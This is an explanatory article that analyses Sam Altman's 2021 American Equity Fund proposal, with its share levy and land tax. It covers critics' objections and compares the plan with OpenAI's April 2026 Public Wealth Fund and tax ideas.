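# Sam Altman's American Equity Fund: the 2021 plan, its critics and OpenAI's later proposals

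## What Altman proposed in 2021, and whether $13,500 a year follows

The American Equity Fund is a proposed fund that would pay every adult US citizen a yearly dividend in cash and company shares, using taxes on large companies and land. Sam Altman proposed it in an essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", on 16 March 2021. He was chief executive of OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded in 2015, and a former president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in start-ups.

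Altman (2021) offered the plan only "in the spirit of a conversation starter", and it never became law. A year later he called his own policy predictions "probably bad". OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026, when it proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which Fortune (2026) described as a nationally managed fund that AI companies would help to seed.

In his 2021 essay, Altman estimated that within ten years each adult could receive about $13,500 a year. That figure drew news coverage. Slashdot, a technology site, relayed a CNBC report under the headline "AI-Generated Wealth Will Enable a $13,500-a-Year Basic Income". A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a work or means test. Altman's dividend differs importantly because most of it would be paid in shares.

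### The case for taxing companies and land

Altman predicts that software that can think and learn will do more and more of the work people are now paid to do, and that the price of many kinds of labour "will fall toward zero". He expects goods to get cheaper as a result, because labour is a large cost at many stages of production. The essay's title refers to Moore's law, under which computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman imagines housing, food and education halving in price at a similar pace.

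The same change shifts income from people who work to people who own assets. A government that relies mainly on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed help. So Altman would tax companies (especially those that use AI) and land, because he expects them to hold most of the wealth.

Altman wants the government to give people ownership as well as cash, because someone who holds a share in Amazon wants its price to go up. He adds that a tax on profits misses much of a company's value, because companies can disguise, defer or offshore their profits.

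Altman had proposed shared ownership before the 2021 essay. In *American Equity*, a blog post that Quartz reported on while he still ran Y Combinator, he suggested giving every adult citizen a yearly share of GDP, starting at a few hundred dollars and rising to 10–20% of GDP once GDP per head had doubled. He wrote little there about where the money would come from, beyond a footnote about taxing capital and labour at the same rates, but he proposed a source of funding in the 2021 essay.

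### How the fund would work

A company's market value is the price of one share times the number of shares, so a company with 1,000 shares at $100 each is worth $100,000. A share levy is a tax on that value that the company pays in its own shares instead of cash. At 2.5%, the company issues 25 new shares and gives them to the fund. Its cash, staff and profits don't change, so it is still worth $100,000, but with 1,025 shares, each is worth about $97.56. The levy dilutes existing owners, meaning that each owns a smaller fraction of the company. Someone who owned a tenth of it now owns about 9.76%.

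One year of the levy would be barely noticeable, but after ten years the original owners would own 78% of the company, and after about 28 years, half. In *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock*, the economists Saez and Zucman (2021) proposed a much smaller levy of the same type, 0.2% a year on large companies in the G20 countries, and openly described it as a gradual socialisation of corporate wealth. Under their scheme the tax authority would resell the shares for cash, whereas Altman's fund would pass them on to citizens.

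The levy would fall on companies "above a certain valuation", a threshold Altman leaves blank. If it covered only listed companies, firms would have a reason to stay private, so he extends it to private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Their tax could build up for a limited number of years until they list on an exchange, and those that stayed private for long could settle in cash. (Saez and Zucman would let private companies pay in shares straight away. That neatly avoids most arguments about what such a company is worth, because 0.2% of its shares is 0.2% of the company at any price.)

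To stop companies from moving abroad, Altman suggests a test based on the percentage of their revenue that comes from America. He defended this at a seminar held by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, published as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Companies already report revenue by region, he said, and a common worldwide rate would remove the reason to move, though he thought that "probably a pipe dream". William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, considered the international side solvable, since the US already taxes foreign companies on what they earn there. Altman said he had not proposed taxing rich individuals instead because a wealth tax on people "would be great but is too difficult to administer", whereas a company's share price is public.

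The fund's other source is a land value tax, a yearly tax on what a plot is worth without its buildings. Altman sets it at 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, payable in dollars. The idea goes back to Henry George, a nineteenth-century American writer who proposed to remedy poverty with a tax equal to the full rental value of unimproved land. Schwartz explains in *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* that a tax on buildings discourages building, but a tax on land cannot reduce the supply of land, which is fixed. Altman also borrows George's argument that the tax is fair because a plot gains value mostly from the companies, transport and restaurants around it, which the landowner did not provide.

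Somebody still has to work out what the bare land is worth. Altman offers a corps of federal assessors, or local assessments with a check built in: if too many sales in a district came in far from the official values, the government would reassess the whole district. Failing that, he would tax land and buildings together at a lower rate. (Schwartz notes that Altman has invested in Valuebase, a start-up that works on land assessment.)

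Every citizen over 18 would receive the yearly distribution in dollars and shares, to use as they liked. They could not sell their future distributions or borrow against them, because people who did so would soon be no better off than before. Altman wants a constitutional amendment to set the allowable range of the tax, so that voters can't keep awarding themselves larger payments. He also says the tax rate on companies must stay well below their average growth rate.

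The full 2.5% would apply only once GDP had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. Altman notes that GDP took 13 years to grow 50% to its 2019 level. That is 3.2% a year, faster than the US economy grew after inflation in that period, so he seems to mean GDP in current dollars. If so, inflation alone could trigger the full rate.

Altman says companies would have an incentive to pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it, which he considers a bigger problem than offshoring, but he doesn't discuss it further. If a company keeps a spare $100, its market value is $100 higher, and it owes the levy on that amount every year. If it pays the $100 out as a dividend, the levy no longer applies to the money, at least until the shareholder buys into another company that owes the levy. A new factory that earned 8% a year would return only about 5.5% to the owners after the levy, so an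 untaxed investment at 6% would be more profitable.

### Rebuilding the sum

The essay gives its assumptions and its answer but omits the steps between them, which are easy to reconstruct. Altman assumes that US companies are worth $50 trillion and privately held land $30 trillion. He also assumes that both values double in ten years and that the new tax then reduces them by 15%.

| | Companies | Land | Total |
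|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50tn | $30tn | $80tn |
| After doubling | $100tn | $60tn | $160tn |
| After a 15% fall | $85tn | $51tn | $136tn |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.125tn | $1.275tn | $3.4tn |
| Per adult (250 million) | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

That is close enough to "about $13,500" to be confident that Altman calculated it this way. In this calculation, 62.5% of the payment is shares, which the headlines left out. Anyone who needed the whole sum for rent would have to sell the shares, and they would fetch less in a bad year for the stock market.

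After five and a half years, the part of the forecast about company values looks on track. Doubling in a decade takes growth of 7.2% a year, which would have put US companies at about $73 trillion by the autumn of 2026. *Research Quarterly* (2026), from the US securities industry's trade body, SIFMA, puts all US listed companies at $78.7 trillion in the third quarter, before that autumn's fall in share prices. Such growth is not extraordinary by recent standards. According to Siblis Research (2025), the market value of US public companies rose by 312.5% from the start of 2010 to the end of 2024, or nearly 10% a year, though that period began soon after the financial crisis.

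Land is harder to judge because the usual statistics combine its value with that of the buildings on it. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) values owner-occupied real estate, including houses, at $49.8 trillion in mid-2026, up from $41.9 trillion at the end of 2022, or about 5% a year. If the value of bare land has risen at a similar rate, it is growing more slowly than Altman assumed, and he acknowledged that he was assuming faster growth than in the past.

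The number of recipients matters less. Altman divides by all 250 million adults although only citizens would qualify, which makes his estimate cautious. With 260 million recipients, the payment would still be about $13,100.

The Federal Reserve's debt figures imply a US GDP of roughly $32.5 trillion in mid-2026. A fund payout of $3.4 trillion a year would be about a tenth of GDP, the bottom of the range Altman had aimed for in his earlier post.

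### Would prices fall by only 15%?

Altman calls the 15% drop "a reasonable assumption" but doesn't explain how he arrived at it. The size of the drop directly affects how much the tax raises, because the tax is a percentage of the value left after the drop.

When buyers can foresee the taxes on an asset, they offer less for it, and its price falls at once. Economists call this tax capitalisation. Saez and Zucman write that, with a discount rate of 4%, their own proposed levy, a permanent 0.2% tax, would lower share values by 0.2/4, or 5%. Their levy is less than a twelfth the size of Altman's, but by this estimate it would produce a third of the fall he allowed for.

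A standard pricing formula makes it possible to run the same test on the American Equity Fund (own calculation, not Altman's). Let *D* be the cash an asset will pay its owners over the next year, *k* the yearly return investors require and *g* the rate at which the cash grows. The price is then

*P = D / (k − g)*

Call *k − g* the yield, *y*; it equals the cash payout as a fraction of the price. A levy at rate *t* costs the owner an extra *t* of the price every year. If investors still insist on the same return, and growth stays the same, the price has to drop to *D / (y + t)*. As a fraction of the old price, the fall is *t / (y + t)*. With *t* at 2.5%:

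| Yield before the levy | Fall in price |
|---|---|
| 2% | 56% |
| 3% | 45% |
| 4% | 38% |
| 14% | 15% |

For the price to fall by Altman's 15%, the asset would need to yield about 14%, so investors would be paying only seven times its yearly payout. Large American companies and land sell for higher multiples of their yearly payouts. Altman says the loss "only will take a few years to recover". At his assumed growth rate, total company value would recover from a 15% fall in a little over two years, but a 56% fall would take nearly twelve.

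How far to trust the formula depends on what else investors can buy. The financial economist Fama (2019) points out in *Wealth Taxes* that a tax that is small relative to an asset's price is usually large relative to its yearly payoff, so it can move prices a lot. Frøseth (2026), in *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation*, argues that Fama overstates the effect. If a tax hits every asset at the same rate, including government bonds, investors can't avoid it by switching assets. They have to accept a lower return on everything, so *k* falls when the tax is imposed and prices don't change.

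That argument is valid under its own assumptions, but it does little to support the American Equity Fund. Frøseth grants that Fama's result holds when investors have an untaxed alternative, and Altman's plan doesn't tax bonds, bank deposits, smaller companies or foreign companies with few American customers. If everyone moved into those, returns on those assets would drop somewhat and share prices would fall less than the table suggests. The fall would have to be much smaller to help the fund, though. At a 2% yield, for share prices to fall by only 15%, investors would have to accept about 2.1 percentage points less return every year, permanently, and so absorb most of the 2.5% levy.

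Denmark offers direct evidence of how a land tax affects prices. Its municipalities could charge between 1.6% and 3.4% of assessed land value a year, a range that includes Altman's 2.5%. In 2007 a reform merged 270 municipalities into 98, and those that merged had to adopt a common rate, so taxes rose for some owners and fell for others for reasons unrelated to their local housing market. *Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou, 2017) compared house sales before and after the reform. Between 2003 and 2007, prices grew about seven percentage points less where the tax rose than where it fell. The detailed estimates are consistent with full capitalisation, meaning that buyers reduced what they paid by the whole present value of the future taxes. The paper uses real interest rates of 2.2% to 3.5% as the plausible range for households' discount rates, so 3% is a reasonable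 guess for the yield on land.

Full capitalisation is not quite settled. Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024) also studied Danish municipal tax changes and dispute it in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*. If they are right, land prices would fall by less, the fund would collect more, and later buyers would bear part of the tax.

Assuming a 2% yield on companies and a 3% yield on land, I again calculate lower values than Altman used: $44 trillion instead of $100 trillion for companies, and $33 trillion instead of $60 trillion for land. The 2.5% tax then raises about $1.9 trillion, or roughly $7,700 per adult, of which $4,400 is in shares. The $7,700 total is a little over half of the $13,500 Altman advertised.

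The delay before the full rate applies would reduce the immediate fall in share prices. If nothing were due for 13 years, the fall at a 2% yield would be about 43% instead of 56%. This would help today's owners more than the fund, because prices would reflect the full levy by the time it applied. Altman is also right that the dividend could be much higher if AI speeds up the economy. But to get back to $13,500 at these yields, asset values before the tax would have to rise to 3.5 times their current level in ten years instead of doubling, which takes growth of more than 13% a year.

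The effect is so large because the levy is large relative to profits. A company that earns 4% of its market value in a year and pays half of that to shareholders has the 2% yield used above. A levy of 2.5% of market value would equal 62.5% of its profit, on top of ordinary corporate tax. After a 56% fall in the company's price, the same profit would be 9% of its market value. The levy would then equal about 28% of profit, but only because shareholders had already taken the loss.

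If companies went on investing as before, they would produce as much as they do now, and the wealth that shareholders lost in share prices would go to citizens as future dividends. Altman's own worry about payouts is a reason to doubt that companies would keep investing as much. Shareholders are mostly well off. Saez and Zucman estimate that the top 1% of American adults by income hold about 30% of all publicly traded shares, counting those held through pension plans. But many ordinary savers also own shares. An adult with $100,000 in shares would lose about $56,000 on the full-rate figures, and would need a little over seven years of $7,700 payments to recover it.

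## Objections from economists and commentators

Critics pressed Altman on many issues besides the fall in asset prices, mostly in two recorded conversations. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, interviewed him for a podcast in June 2021. The following year Altman discussed the plan with Gale at the GovAI seminar, chaired by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. There Altman defended shared ownership confidently but was much less sure of the details. He told the audience to take his technology forecasts seriously, but said that on economics and policy he was "well out of my depth".

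### Will rent and care get cheaper?

Altman promised that $13,500 would buy much more in ten years than it did in 2021, so the value of his plan depends heavily on prices. Gale doubted that they would fall evenly. Labour-heavy services tend to get more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more productive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes as long as it did 300 years ago, but as wages rise elsewhere, barbershops have to pay more to keep their staff, so haircuts cost more. Gale expected healthcare and education to lag behind computing because they involve so much human contact. But he thought Altman could "claim a victory" if productivity in half the economy doubled every four years.

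The essay's answer is that AI doctors and teachers will do the work. But Altman also told the seminar that people will go on wanting contact with other people and will pay extra for things made by hand. Anything they insist on getting from a human will stay subject to Baumol's cost disease, which depends on wages rising elsewhere. If AI pushed wages down instead, workers who lost their jobs would compete for jobs in care and teaching, and those services would get cheaper because the people providing them earned less.

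Altman's case is harder to make for housing, because he describes robots that build a house cheaply "on land you already own", while his revenue forecast assumes that land doubles in price over a decade. If land makes up half the value of a $400,000 house and the cost of building halves every two years, then after ten years the building would cost about $6,000 and the land $400,000, so a buyer would pay slightly more than before. The land tax would lower the purchase price, but the buyer would then owe the tax every year. Zoning rules, which limit what owners may build, would also keep homes scarce however cheap construction became.

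### Avoidance and rival taxes

Gale said he loved "the idea of making everybody an owner", but he worried about administering the tax. If the government taxed companies and land, he argued, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that this wouldn't matter much, because a yacht doesn't rise in value or compound, and someone who leaves a billion dollars unspent makes everyone else's dollars worth more. He accepted some unfairness over art and boats in return for a tax the government could collect.

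That deals with yachts but not with bonds, which do compound. Saez and Zucman acknowledge that a tax on shares gives companies a reason to borrow instead of issuing stock. At Altman's rate, a company worth $100 billion with no debt would owe $2.5 billion a year. If it borrowed $50 billion and bought back half its shares, the remaining shares would be worth about $50 billion and the levy would drop to $1.25 billion, although the business had not changed. The investors who sold could even lend the company the money by buying its bonds. The risk of bankruptcy limits how much a company can borrow, but saving 2.5% a year on everything it borrows would justify a fair amount of risk. Saez and Zucman suggest taxing corporate bonds as well, and Altman would probably have to do the same.

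Altman's revenue threshold for private companies leaves another gap, because an AI start-up that investors valued at $50 billion would owe nothing until its yearly sales passed $1 billion. Saez and Zucman set their threshold at a valuation of $1 billion instead.

Robert Long, who is not a tax specialist, asked at the seminar how the test for offshore companies would work and what percentage of Alphabet's revenue comes from America (about half). Altman replied that companies already report revenue by region. This makes the test feasible but doesn't settle where the cut-off should be. Any cut-off creates a cliff. If it were 50%, a company with 51% of its revenue from America would owe the whole levy, while one with 49% would owe nothing. Saez and Zucman avoid this by charging foreign companies in proportion to their sales in the country. If Toyota made 20% of its sales in Germany, Germany could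 charge it a fifth of the full rate. Toyota would have to give up its German customers to escape the charge, since moving its headquarters would make no difference.

The two plans differ most in scale. Saez and Zucman estimate that their 0.2% tax would raise about $60 billion a year in the US, or $240 for each of 250 million adults. They point out that American mutual funds charged savers average fees of about 0.5% in 2018, more than twice their proposed tax rate. Altman's rate is five times the average fee. His tax could be collected the way they propose, but their case for a light tax doesn't apply to a rate that high.

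Gale proposed another way to tax the rich, a value-added tax combined with a basic income. A value-added tax is a sales tax that businesses pay in stages along the supply chain and that consumers mostly bear. If the rate were 10% and everyone received $5,000 a year, someone who spent $20,000 would pay $2,000 in tax and end up $3,000 ahead, while someone who spent $200,000 would end up $15,000 behind. Gale said he had found in his own research that this combination could be more progressive than the income tax.

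A tax on spending also avoids a problem that troubled Altman. Because it doesn't reduce the return on saving, it gives companies no new reason to pay money out instead of investing it. Its weakness, as Gale conceded, is that a family that saves its fortune and builds a dynasty doesn't pay. It also doesn't make anyone an owner, which was Altman's main aim.

Gale was harsher about Bill Gates's proposed robot tax. He said he didn't know what a robot was, since a washing machine and Microsoft Windows both save labour, and he saw no sense in taxing investment that the government otherwise subsidises. Fortune (2026) mentions newer ideas for taxes on computing power and on tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes. These taxes avoid Gale's first complaint because a company can count both, but his second still applies.

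### The land tax

Buyers pay one price for a house and its plot, so an assessor has to estimate how much of it is for the land. One method is to look at sales of empty plots nearby, but few come up in a crowded city. Another is to subtract the cost of replacing the building, reduced for wear, from the total price. Altman's check against sale prices wouldn't catch a mistake in the split, because a sale price reveals only the total. If an assessor attributed $40,000 too much of a house's value to the land, its owner would pay an extra $1,000 a year in tax.

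Danish municipalities tax assessed land values, so assessing land is possible, but its accuracy is in doubt. Lars Doucet, a game designer who became a prominent Georgist (a follower of Henry George), devotes one part of his series *Does Georgism Work?* to the question. He and Will Jarvis went on to run Valuebase, the start-up that Altman backed. In *Open Thread 290* on Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, the two reported partnerships with a major US city and a foreign country.

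Homeowners would pay the 2.5% land tax and receive the dividend. A single adult receiving $13,500 a year would break even on land worth $540,000. With the lower dividend of about $7,700 estimated earlier, the break-even point would be $308,000. A typical American house costs a little over $400,000 including the land, so most homeowners would gain from the yearly payments, though their land would also sell for less.

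A bigger difficulty is that landowners would owe the land tax in dollars, but only about $3,300 of the $7,700 would be cash, enough to cover the tax on $132,000 of land. Anyone with land worth more than that would have to sell shares or find the money elsewhere, and would still owe local property tax. Saez and Zucman blame the demise of Europe's wealth taxes partly on this kind of problem, since those taxes could cause hardship for people with valuable houses and little cash.

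A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten raises a political problem. Under a land tax, the median homeowner may see little financial gain from nearby growth and fear that the tax will make their home unaffordable. If many homeowners think this way, the tax would give them another reason to defend the zoning rules that keep housing expensive.

The US Constitution is a more serious obstacle. The Supreme Court's *Moore et ux. v. United States* (2024) describes taxes on persons or property as direct taxes, which Congress must apportion among the states by population. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) explains that Congress sets the total it wants to raise and then assigns each state its share. The Heritage Foundation gives the example of a $100 million tax on real estate. A state with a tenth of the population would have to raise $10 million regardless of what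 its land is worth, so the rate would have to be higher where land is cheap.

The differences would be extreme for Altman's land tax. On the lower estimate, it would raise about $0.8 trillion a year, or roughly $2,400 for every US resident. Using Altman's forecast of land values and a 3% yield, land in a state with half the national average of land value per resident would earn about $2,650 per resident, and the tax would take over nine-tenths of it. In a state with twice the average, the same $2,400 would take less than a quarter. In 1861, Congress passed the last tax that it acknowledged as direct.

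The Sixteenth Amendment freed income taxes from apportionment, and another amendment could do the same for land taxes. Altman wants an amendment to limit the tax, but it would also have to authorise the land tax. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

It is less clear whether the share levy would count as a direct tax. Glogower (2024), in *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*, warns that the Court's practice of sorting taxes by formal category could bar a federal wealth tax, and argues that the practice gives apportionment too large a role. Congress could try to defend the levy as an excise on doing business as a corporation, since the National Constitution Center lists taxes on corporate income among excises, which only have to be uniform across the country. But the levy falls on a company's value whether or not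 it has earned anything, and the Court upheld the tax in *Moore* because it fell on income a company had already realised. The share levy would have a chance in court, whereas a land tax without apportionment would almost certainly fail.

### Would the winners allow it?

Klein asked whether the people who gain wealth and power from AI would really "offer themselves up for more taxation" or would fight it, according to excerpts from his introduction on Deric Bownds' MindBlog (2021). Altman himself expects power to shift from labour to capital. If that happens, the tax would become harder to pass as the need for it grows, because workers who can no longer threaten to strike would have less power to force a tax on the companies that replaced them.

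Altman relies on voters for support, and predicts in his essay that politicians who embrace the fund early will become "enormously popular". He recalls that Franklin Roosevelt built a safety net during the Great Depression that nobody would have thought possible five years earlier. At the seminar he said people seemed ready for real change, but he was reluctant even to guess how to make the plan politically feasible. His proposal to start with small payments might help, since people who already receive a dividend will defend it. But it also postpones the full tax rate until the economy has grown by half, when the companies that owe the tax would have more money to spend on lobbying.

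The levy would shift some power to citizens over time by giving them a growing fraction of each company. How much would depend on the shares' voting rights, and Altman doesn't say whether the shares must have any. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control their companies through special shares with extra votes, so either company could give away a fifth of its stock and leave the same people in charge. Citizens who sold their shares would also give up any votes attached to them.

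Zoe Cremer asked why Altman preferred land taxes and distributed ownership to letting citizens control policy directly. Altman said both approaches were necessary. He wanted the public to help set the limits within which advanced AI operates, but he didn't want the whole world to vote on every use of it.

### Work and contribution

The economist Daniel Susskind raised what he calls the contribution problem. He argued that people feel solidarity partly because they see everyone contributing through work and taxes. A basic income or a universal stake in companies shares out money but gives people no way to contribute, and those who work may come to resent those who don't.

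Altman agreed strongly, calling basic income only half the solution and saying that "universal basic meaning" mattered as much or more. He hoped people would make art and games, do useful things for their communities, and help decide what values AI should follow. When Markus Anderljung, another participant, asked whether future jobs would have economic value, Altman said that many would look frivolous by today's standards, just as many of today's jobs would have looked frivolous to people centuries ago.

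Gale addressed the related fear that people with a basic income would stop working. He thought the existing studies showed a modest reduction in work, and that the benefits of food and shelter far outweighed it. If voters still worried, the government could add a job guarantee or a wage subsidy, though he found a work requirement "a little more Orwellian".

Altman helped fund a direct test. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that began at Y Combinator, ran a trial in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. It chose 1,000 low-income adults at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and used much of the extra time for leisure. They didn't move into noticeably better jobs.

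The payment of $12,000 a year was close to Altman's dividend, and the result fits Gale's reading. But the participants knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. A trial of this kind also can't answer Susskind's question about what would hold a society together if many people had no useful work to do, because it measured how much people worked when jobs were available. A wage subsidy wouldn't help in that situation either, because some people would have no wages to subsidise. Gale said he didn't know what to do if labour income fell to zero.

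### Shares or cash

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asked why the fund should give people shares in companies when it could tax capital and pay out the money. Gale thought shares would make little difference at first but might over ten or twenty years, because he expected people to keep shares more often than they saved cash, and many Americans have no net worth. Returning to his Amazon example, Altman said that if the share price rose by 25%, people who had received $3,000 in cash would resent Jeff Bezos for getting richer, while those who had received a share would be pleased about their own gain.

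Both answers depend on people keeping their shares, but Altman would let them sell immediately. People who needed money for rent would probably sell first, mostly to buyers who could hold the shares for longer. After some years, ownership might be nearly as concentrated as before, although the poor would have received cash for their shares.

A fund that kept the shares would prevent this, but its payments would be smaller. Suppose it collected the full levy for ten years and so owned about 22% of every company. If companies were then paying out $2 trillion a year (2% of the $100 trillion that Altman forecasts), the fund could give each adult about $1,750 in cash, compared with the $4,400 in shares estimated earlier. Its income would keep growing as it acquired more of each company, but citizens would depend on the government to manage it. Scott Stanford objects to this dependence in *Americans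 Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, which responds to the AI-stake proposals of 2026. He says those proposals all leave the shares with the government. His objection does not apply to Altman's 2021 plan, which gives the shares to citizens.

### People outside America

Jenny Xiao asked what would happen to countries that don't develop advanced AI. Many poorer countries grew by offering cheap labour, and richer ones may no longer need it. Altman said the world would eventually need a global solution, which America might prototype. Later, with low confidence, he suggested that low-wage countries could benefit most from AI because goods would get cheaper. Gale expected that, until there was a global scheme, resources would flow towards the US and Europe and the gap between rich and poor countries would widen.

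The American Equity Fund would not narrow that gap. Part of the market value of a company like Alphabet comes from customers abroad, but only American citizens would receive its shares. Saez and Zucman consider dividing the revenue from their tax among all countries, for example by population. The tax would raise an estimated $180 billion a year across the G20, or only about $22 for each person in the world. Altman's rate, applied to the same companies with no fall in their prices, would raise that to about $280. This would matter a great deal to someone living on $2 a day, but it is about a fiftieth of what he promised each American.

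## OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund proposal of April 2026

After 2021 Altman moved further away from cash payments. On the All-In podcast in May 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute", under which everyone would receive a share of the computing power that runs an advanced AI model. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes him as imagining "a slice of GPT-7's compute" (GPT-7 was a hypothetical future model) for each person to use, resell or donate to cancer research. He thought this share could become more valuable than money as AI became a bigger part of people's lives, because its owner would have part of the productivity. TechSpot noted that he still saw benefits in a basic income.

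A shareholder owns a claim on a company's profits, while someone with a slice of compute has to use it or find a buyer. If a slice of fixed size brings in $100 a month and better chips halve the price of computing, it will bring in $50. A fixed fraction of all the world's compute would hold its value better, since the total grows as the price falls, but somebody would have to hand over part of every new data centre. In his brief remarks, Altman did not say who.

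In April 2026 Altman told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in universal basic income "as much as I once did". According to AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*, he called a fixed cash payment useful but not enough for what people would need. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as now preferring collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". This is only partly a reversal, because nearly two-thirds of his 2021 dividend would have been in shares. Weeks worries that private schemes such as compute credits would make people dependent on companies, and she wants redistribution through legislation and progressive taxes. Her worry applies more to compute than to shares, because credit for one company's model is worthless if the company stops running it.

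OpenAI's policy papers of 2025 were mostly about growth. In January, OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) predicted that AI would bring industry back across the country. Its summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists requests for nationwide rules, common export policies, infrastructure and AI education, but no way of sharing wealth. In March, OpenAI told the White House that AI would set off a "flywheel" of freedom, productivity and prosperity. In an October submission, OpenAI (2025) asked for investment in manufacturing, energy and worker training. Training and new factories help people who earn wages, but Altman had argued in 2021 that AI would undermine wages.

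### What the April paper proposes

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI went much further in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The 13-page paper presents 20 ideas, which OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists in a line each. Eleven are about the economy, including benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and nine are about safety and oversight. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* that OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the paper. It therefore states a company position, whereas the 2021 essay stated Altman's own.

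OpenAI warns in its paper that the gains from AI could go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI", a line quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. The paper's most direct remedy is the Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. The passage on the fund is only a few sentences long, and Gardels reprints it in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

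The passage doesn't name a manager. OpenAI's one-line summary calls the fund a "national investment fund", and The Next Web (2026) described it as nationally managed. Both descriptions could fit the Treasury, an independent board or private managers under contract. The choice matters because whoever ran the fund might vote its shares in companies that the government also regulates.

The Next Web also reported that AI companies would contribute some of the starting money. Under the weaker wording Gardels reprints, the government and the industry would only decide jointly "how to best seed the Fund", so a company could agree to that and contribute nothing. The Next Web compares the fund to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. But Alaska's constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go to its fund, and OpenAI's paper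 proposes no equivalent rule.

Once it had money, the fund "could invest in diversified, long-term assets", including both AI companies and other businesses that adopt AI. Citizens' returns would then not depend on the success of one AI laboratory. A fund that started with donated shares in a few AI companies would have to sell some of them to diversify.

The fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", but the paper gives no amount, which would depend mainly on the fund's size. At a payout of 4% of its value a year, the fund would need $6.25 trillion to give 250 million adults $1,000 each annually (own calculation). Matching Altman's $13,500 would take about $84 trillion, more than all US listed companies were worth in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies alone could not supply that. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its spring funding round, according to CFO Dive,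 so a fund that owned the whole company could pay each adult about $136 a year at the same rate.

### The tax ideas

OpenAI makes its tax suggestions under a separate heading. It says policymakers "could" rely more on taxes on capital (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess sounds like Jamie Dimon's*). The options it mentions are higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly new taxes "related to automated labor". The Decoder explains that these taxes are meant to keep programmes such as Social Security funded if AI shrinks the wages that now support them. Firms that keep and retrain workers would get incentives linked to wages.

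The 2026 paper proposes the taxes and the fund separately and doesn't earmark any tax for the fund, whereas the taxes in the 2021 plan were meant to finance that plan's fund.

The taxes would also work differently from the share levy. Capital gains tax applies to the profit from selling an asset for more than it cost, so a founder who never sells owes none. Under current US law, the gain is never subject to income tax if the founder holds the shares until death. Altman's levy would reduce the same founder's holding every year.

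Corporate income tax depends on profit, which Altman had called too easy to disguise, defer or offshore. It would also raise much less than his levy at any likely rate. For a company worth $100 billion with a taxable profit of $5 billion, Altman's levy would cost $2.5 billion a year in shares, while raising the corporate tax rate by five percentage points would cost $250 million.

A tax on "AI-driven returns" could raise more from fewer companies, but someone would have to decide which returns AI had produced. If a supermarket chain used AI to plan its deliveries and its profits rose, some of the increase might come from the software and some from cheaper fuel. Gale's objection to robot taxes, that almost any machine saves labour, applies to a tax on automated labour too, and the paper contains no definition that would answer it.

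### What is left of the 2021 plan

| | American Equity Fund (2021) | Public Wealth Fund (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Altman, personally | OpenAI |
| Money from companies | Compulsory, every year | Undecided |
| Rate | 2.5% of market value, in shares | None given |
| Land | Taxed at 2.5% a year | No land tax |
| Who holds the shares | Citizens | The fund |
| What citizens receive | Shares and dollars | Returns from the fund |
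| Amount | About $13,500 a year within ten years | None given |
| Who qualifies | Citizens over 18 | "Every citizen" |

OpenAI's proposal keeps two of Altman's ideas, that everyone should own part of the economy that AI creates and that taxes should shift from labour to capital. It drops every provision that would have required companies to pay into the fund.

OpenAI's revenue is far above the 2021 plan's $1 billion threshold for private companies, so at the spring valuation it would owe about $21 billion in shares every year under the full 2.5% levy. A company might hesitate to propose that to its investors, though OpenAI has not given this as its reason for leaving the levy out. The 2026 proposal gives no figures, so readers cannot check it as they can check the sum in Altman's essay.

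The word "seed" also suggests a single contribution at the start, whereas the levy would have given citizens a further 2.5% of each company every year. A fund that received one donation and paid out all its returns would never own a larger fraction of the economy than it did on the first day. To increase that fraction, it would need new contributions or have to keep some of its returns.

Citizens could sell shares under Altman's plan but not with OpenAI's fund, because the fund itself would hold them. Citizens might also feel less like owners under the proposal, since a yearly payment from a national fund can look like another government benefit.

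The paper also mostly drops universal basic compute. The closest proposal is a "Right to AI", which OpenAI compares to mass literacy and rural electricity, according to The Decoder. It would include free or cheap access to AI, but people couldn't resell that access, as they could the share of compute Altman proposed.

### How critics and supporters responded

Goldman quotes Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Leicht argued that changes this large take heavy political work, so a company that proposes them without working for them can look constructive without being constrained. He wanted the AI industry to use its lobbying money and skill to promote such an agenda.

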